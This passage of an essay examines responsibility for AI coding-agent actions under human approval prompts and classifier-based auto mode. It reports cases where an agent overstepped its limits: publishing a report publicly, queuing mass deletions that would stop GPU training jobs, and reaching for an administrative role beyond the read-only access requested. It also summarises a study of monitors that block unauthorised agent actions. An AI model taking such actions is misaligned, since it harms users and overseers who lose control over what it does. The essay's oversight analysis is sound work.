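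A second person can also make things worse, because the engineer may check less knowing that the administrator will look, and the administrator may assume that the engineer knows what the command is for. In Cymek's monitoring experiment, pairs did no better than one person until each partner expected feedback on their own performance. The company could separately ask the engineer to confirm that the task required a deletion and the administrator to confirm that the target was a test database. It would then be fairly clear who had made which mistake.

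How managers describe an agent may affect how well people check it. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers framed the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. The responsibility placed on individuals for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the responsibility placed on the AI rose by 8. This fits the loan studies, in which people took a smaller share of the blame when working with a human colleague than with an AI system. A company that wants its approvers to feel responsible should probably avoid introducing the agent as a new team member.

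### When a classifier decides

Automated review is now the main alternative. Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

The user's standing rules apply before the classifier does, except that auto mode ignores "allow" rules broad enough to permit almost any code to run. The classifier never approves some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add other actions that the classifier must refuse even when a user asks for an exception.

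Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried a mass shutdown of processes and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. And when someone asked it to arrange read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. A tired approver could have missed any of these. But Anthropic chose to publish these successes, so they are weak evidence of how often the classifier fails.

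Hossain and colleagues tested a similar division of labour in which the monitor could block actions outright. Blocking reduced the number of attacks in which one agent carried out unauthorised actions from 52 of 120 to 6, and from 58 to 7 for a second agent. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. But when the records were incomplete, the monitor blocked so many uncertain cases that the agents completed only about 77% of legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest sending those cases to a person with a statement of what evidence is missing. This seems a much better use of an approver than asking them to confirm hundreds of harmless commands, although nobody has yet tested whether people judge uncertain cases well.

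Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible, but it only helps people who know that a change is high-stakes. The engineer thought the command would change a test database and so had no reason to leave auto mode. A company could avoid relying on that knowledge by making its production database reject any deletion without a separate human approval, whichever mode the agent is in.

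### Who answers for an action that nobody approved?

If auto mode had let the deletion through, the engineer would never have seen the command, so it would make no sense to blame them for misjudging it. They might still be responsible for something else, such as giving the agent a vague task or choosing to run it without approval prompts.

Responsibility depends largely on who chose the mode. Where auto mode is the default, an engineer who left the setting alone barely made a choice, and Anthropic made most of the decision. If the company's administrator fixed auto mode for everyone, the company made the decision. If the engineer turned off all checks to save time, the engineer made it and has much more to answer for.

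Some users who had set another default saw a one-time prompt asking whether to switch to auto mode. This is also an approval prompt, and accepting it approves every later action that the classifier allows. A person who accepts can reasonably answer for taking on a known level of risk, but not for a particular deletion three weeks later. To accept that risk knowingly, they would need to know how often the classifier fails and on what kinds of action.

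The developer takes on more moral responsibility when its classifier replaces the user's judgement, because the developer decides what the classifier sees and how cautious it is. The developer can also measure the classifier's errors across many users, which no single approver can do. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's framework leads to the same conclusion.

The financial burden doesn't shift in the same way, because the developers' standard terms apply whether or not anyone approved the action. Removing the approval prompt may therefore give users less control over the agent's actions while leaving them to pay about as much when one causes a loss.

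Users have arguably not lost much. If people catch 14% of dangerous commands and a classifier catches 89%, an engineer who insists on approving everything personally may be choosing the weaker safeguard. That is a strong argument for using automated review to prevent harm, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier misses. A developer that promotes its classifier as better than human review has a hard time arguing that a human should have caught them.

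### Name a person, or govern the system?

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 72% of the 29 respondents agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral.

Many who agreed with the statement worried about excuses for avoiding responsibility. Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, thinks that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies and governments to avoid responsibility. He summarized the result as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents this way. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global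 Management would avoid treating them this way for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine elsewhere.

The article recommends that companies name an accountable human for every decision, because courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. It also recommends that they govern the whole system, not just the agent. The panel's vote does not directly support either recommendation, because the question was only about treating agents as decision makers.

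Naming a human for every decision isn't practical when an agent takes hundreds of small steps an hour. If each action needs approval, the easy way to comply is to name whoever clicked, and that person may be a scapegoat. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, uses the term "accountability theater" for a reviewer who lacks the time, training or authority to challenge an AI system's answer. In CBINEWS's *让AI问责制落地的六种方法* (2026), a Chinese trade report, David DuChene, who works for a company that helps businesses deploy AI, says he has seen companies that have an owner on paper but reopen the question of who is responsible after a failure, and end up blaming whoever was closest to the damage.

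Defenders of naming one person reply that when responsibility is shared, often nobody acts. Joe Wilson, chief information officer of the software company CSG, argues in the same report that accountability requires one directly responsible person, and his company names that person when a project starts. Someone who knows they will have to explain a failure has good reason to demand enough time, clear information and the power to say no. Cymek's experiment with pairs gives this some support.

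The reply works only if the person can refuse the role or change its terms. A head of data systems who is named before the agent goes into use can insist on separate credentials for test work and delay the launch until they exist. An engineer who learns from a log that they were the accountable human had no chance to set such conditions. The named person also has little practical power if they have to explain the delay to a manager whenever they refuse a command, but can approve one without explanation.

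The two recommendations are easier to combine if companies make each person answerable for the decisions that person controls. At the medical supply company, one manager would answer for which credentials agents can reach, another for choosing the approval mode and checking that it works, and the engineer for the instructions and for any prompt clear enough to judge. DuChene suggests asking who would write the report if the system caused a loss tomorrow. The manager in charge of credentials should write most of the report on the deleted orders.
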